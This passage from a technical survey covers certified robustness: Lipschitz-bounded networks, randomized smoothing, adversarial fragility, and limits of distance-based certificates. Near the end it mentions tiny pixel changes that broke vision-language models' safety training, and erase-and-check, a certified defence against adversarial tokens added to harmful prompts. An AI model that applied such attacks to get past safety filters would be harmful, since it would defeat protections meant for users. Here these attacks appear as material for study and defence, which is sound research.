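The paper extends the limit to spectral norms by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. This is false, since a column of two ones has spectral norm √2 and largest row sum 1. But for |x| and one hidden layer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same minimum of 2.

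The experiments were consistent with the argument. On handwritten digits, a stronger penalty on k reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones, which suggests underfitting.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict classification. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same predictions, so it has the same accuracy and the same resistance to attack. They also prove that for any two classes separated by a positive distance, some network with Lipschitz constant 1 makes no errors. To test this, they trained a network with constant 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy.

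The rescaling argument refutes the fourth premise as a claim about accuracy, because a network can have a decision boundary of any shape with gentle slopes if small margins are acceptable. But rescaling doesn't change the certified radius, because it shrinks the margin and the bound by the same factor. For example, a ReLU network that computes |x| still gets a certified radius half as large as it should be.

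Newer architectures remove the second premise. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that networks with GroupSort activations and layers of norm 1 can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1. Residual layers also help, since x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, and CPL networks use layers of this form with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the GroupSort proof applies when length is measured by the largest coordinate, and that nobody has proved a comparable result for functions with several outputs.

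The remaining drawback appears in training. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the score of an input 0.5 from the boundary can't exceed 0.5. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is then at least 0.474, even though the prediction is correct. Béthune and colleagues suggest this is why such networks seem inexpressive. Multiplying the scores by 20 inside the loss lowers this minimum to 0.00005, so training can concentrate on the images the network still gets wrong. With a suitable factor, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

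With a large factor, training also has little reason to widen margins that are already positive, so certified radii shrink. With a very small factor, training maximizes the average margin instead, and accuracy can collapse. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the largest average certificate, counting misclassified inputs as negative, can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap. Reports of an average certified radius should therefore always include the accuracy.

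The best compromise at maximum accuracy is a score equal to the signed distance from the ideal boundary. Its certificates are exact, but constructing it requires knowing that boundary. In practice, networks with Lipschitz constant 1 have trouble learning large margins. The BRONet paper attributes this to their limited capacity. That explanation is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' theorem, which allows networks of any size.

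### When large derivatives prove fragility

A large gradient proves that an adversarial example is nearby only if the margin is also small and the gradient changes little around the input. Entesari and colleagues use these conditions to prove that some images have adversarial examples.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, establish all three for convolutional networks with random weights. Their networks have one output, whose sign is the predicted class. The main idea of the proof has three parts, each true with high probability:

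1. The output at the chosen input is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient there has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has norm at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The full proof shows that a single gradient step also reverses the sign. Multiplying the output by a constant scales a and C by the same factor, so the distance 2a/C stays the same.

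The lower bound on the gradient holds because the Frobenius norm of the convolutional layers' Jacobian stays large under random weights. To bound how much the gradient changes, Daniely and Mehalel prove that the singular values of each random convolution stay below a constant that doesn't depend on image size.

For any fixed input x with entries between −1 and 1, the theorem gives a successful step with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights. If most entries are well away from zero, the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. This is about the size of one typical entry. As a fraction of ‖x‖, the length is of order 1/√d, which is about 1/388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies this fraction, so we can't tell from it whether the change would be visible.

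This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order. The result does depend on several assumptions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, as at the start of training.
- The depth is constant, and the number of channels can't grow too much from one layer to the next.
- Images wrap around at their edges.
- The activation is smooth and keeps a substantial slope for large inputs of at least one sign. This excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to it. It also excludes tanh, which flattens on both sides.

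The theorem shows that fragility can be present before training begins, so training doesn't have to create it. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights depend on the data, so it leaves open whether training removes the fragility. The certified networks with Lipschitz constant 1 show that suitable training can at least guarantee that a prediction stays the same within a small radius of an input.

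### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a derivative bound without restricting the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class that wins most often. Let p(x) be the probability that the network predicts a given class after noise of standard deviation s. The slope of p along a unit vector v is the average, over noise vectors δ, of

(1 if the network predicts the class at x + δ, otherwise 0) × (δ·v)/s²

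This average is largest if the network predicts the class exactly when δ·v is positive, and its maximum value is 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s. So p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/s for any classifier, even a discontinuous one.

A tighter result uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/s, so the difference between two classes has constant at most 2/s. Dividing the margin on this scale by 2/s gives the certified radius:

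R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. In the example network, the boundary is a straight line and the noise moves the input across it with a known probability. For every s, the formula gives R = 0.707, the exact distance to the boundary.

But software has to estimate the probabilities from samples and allow for sampling error. With s = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 10,000 samples would typically certify a radius of about 0.68 in the example, and 1,000 samples about 0.63. The number of samples also limits the radius. When every sample gives the same class, the certified radius is about 2.5s with 1,000 samples, 3.2s with 10,000 and 3.8s with 100,000. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

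Delattre and Cao (2025) report in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that smoothing usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one evaluation. Hu and colleagues say that this much sampling has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer. They also object to smoothing's failure rate, which is typically below 0.1%, because they consider any such uncertainty unacceptable for security-critical uses.

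However, smoothing works with much larger and more accurate networks. One version removes the noise with a diffusion model, then applies an off-the-shelf image classifier. Delattre and Cao credit it with the best certified results on ImageNet. They report that smoothing certifies radii up to about 3, compared with about 0.5 for Lipschitz methods. The 0.5 figure is typical, but Lipschitz methods can certify larger radii. In 2026, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.

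*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) makes the most direct comparison, using networks that assign a class to every pixel. At radius 0.17, smoothing an ordinary network gave better results than a Lipschitz-bounded network once smoothing used 120 evaluations per image. When the paper applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz-bounded network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better, and the Lipschitz certificate was over 2,000 times faster at equal robustness. Much of smoothing's advantage at moderate sample sizes therefore seems to come from the ordinary network's higher accuracy rather than from a tighter certificate.

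Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack also bracket the true robust accuracy in randomized smoothing, but the attack must target the smoothed classifier because the certificate doesn't apply to the original network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that assuming a Lipschitz constant for the underlying network brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack. It presents the improved figures as approximations that help explain the gap, not as guarantees.

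### Changes that a small distance does not cover

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning move it a large Euclidean distance. Take a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and a few pixels wide, on a black background. Shifting it sideways by one pixel switches 40 pixels between black and white, a distance of 6.3. Rotating it by 6 degrees about its centre moves its ends by about one pixel, but the distance is about 3.8. The largest radius in Singla and Feizi's digit experiments was 1.58, which covers a rotation of this stroke by about 2.5 degrees.

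Patches exceed the usual radii even more easily. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or 1.73, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the earlier tables. Changing a 5 by 5 patch can produce a length of up to 8.7. A network may still classify rotated or patched images correctly, but a certificate that covers only small distances provides no evidence either way.

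When an input change has only a few parameters, one can instead bound the margin's derivative with respect to those parameters. For rotation, this derivative is the dot product of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels and the rate at which the pixels change with the angle. Bounding it over a range of angles gives a certificate in degrees.

For text, there isn't even an obvious way to measure the distance between two inputs. Delattre and Cao note that a "small" change to a prompt has no clear definition, and that prompt attacks need not keep their changes within any size limit. Rewording a request can replace most of its tokens without changing its meaning, whereas adding the single word "not" reverses it.

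Changing a token also causes a large change inside the model. In a transformer of width 1,280, layer normalisation typically gives each token's vector a length of about 36. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so replacing one with another is a change of about 51. For a margin of 10, the layer-by-layer attention bound of about 10²²⁷ from the earlier GPT-2 calculation would give a radius of around 10⁻²²⁶, which is far smaller than the change from any token substitution.

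Models that accept images as well as text are partly an exception, because pixel values can change continuously. Delattre and Cao cite experiments in which tiny pixel changes broke the safety training of vision-language models every time. A distance bound could in principle address that threat, but Delattre and Cao know of no single measure that covers simultaneous changes to the image and the text.

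### Attempts on language models

Recent work obtains robustness certificates for language models by bounding only part of the network. *WARP* (2026) corrects errors in a transformer by adjusting an inner layer, then computes a certified radius by dividing the margin by twice a Lipschitz bound. The bound covers only the adjusted layer, its activation and the final classifier, which avoids multiplying attention bounds. But the radius measures distance from the representation entering the adjusted layer. The certificate doesn't show how far changing a word would move that representation, so it gives no guarantee about changes to the prompt.

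*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives a radius for changes to the input of a model that reasons in several steps. The radius shrinks as the input vectors get longer. The theorem applies to linear self-attention, which has no softmax, so its radii are not certificates for the language models people use.

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the fact that ordinary self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the input vectors have bounded norm. That constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens. In a model with 32 attention layers, doubling the number of tokens could multiply a layer-by-layer bound by up to 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, so a finite constant may still give a radius too small to be useful.

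Certificates that count edits are easier to interpret. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of edit distance. A single evaluation certifies a text classifier against a whole number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing, and its radius is the number of tokens an attacker may replace. A radius of 2 doesn't cover a paraphrase that replaces ten tokens. Both methods certify a class label, not the content of a generated answer.

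Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, certifies a safety filter placed in front of a language model. It deletes up to d tokens from a prompt in every permitted way and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original, so the certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. The method needs only d + 1 checks if the attacker can add tokens only at the end. It needs about 79 million checks if the attacker can insert up to five tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt.

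For language models, these edit-based certificates are more informative than current Euclidean radii, but they cover only a few edits and a limited set of outputs. Delattre and Cao also call the available defences against prompt attacks narrow.

### Checklist for reading a reported bound

- Find out which output the norm describes, and look for the margin that goes with it. A norm without a margin gives no radius.
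- Check whether the number is a point measurement or a region bound, and whether the region contains the whole certified ball.
- Convert the radius to the original input units, and make sure the norm matches the perturbations that matter.
- Prefer certified accuracy at a stated radius to an average radius.
- Compare it with accuracy under a strong attack on the same network, at the same radius and in the same norm.
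- For randomised smoothing, look for the noise level, the number of samples, the failure probability and the number of test inputs.
- Check whether the perturbation applies to the raw input or to an internal representation.
- Calculate the length of a realistic rotation, patch or word change. If it exceeds the radius, the certificate doesn't cover it.
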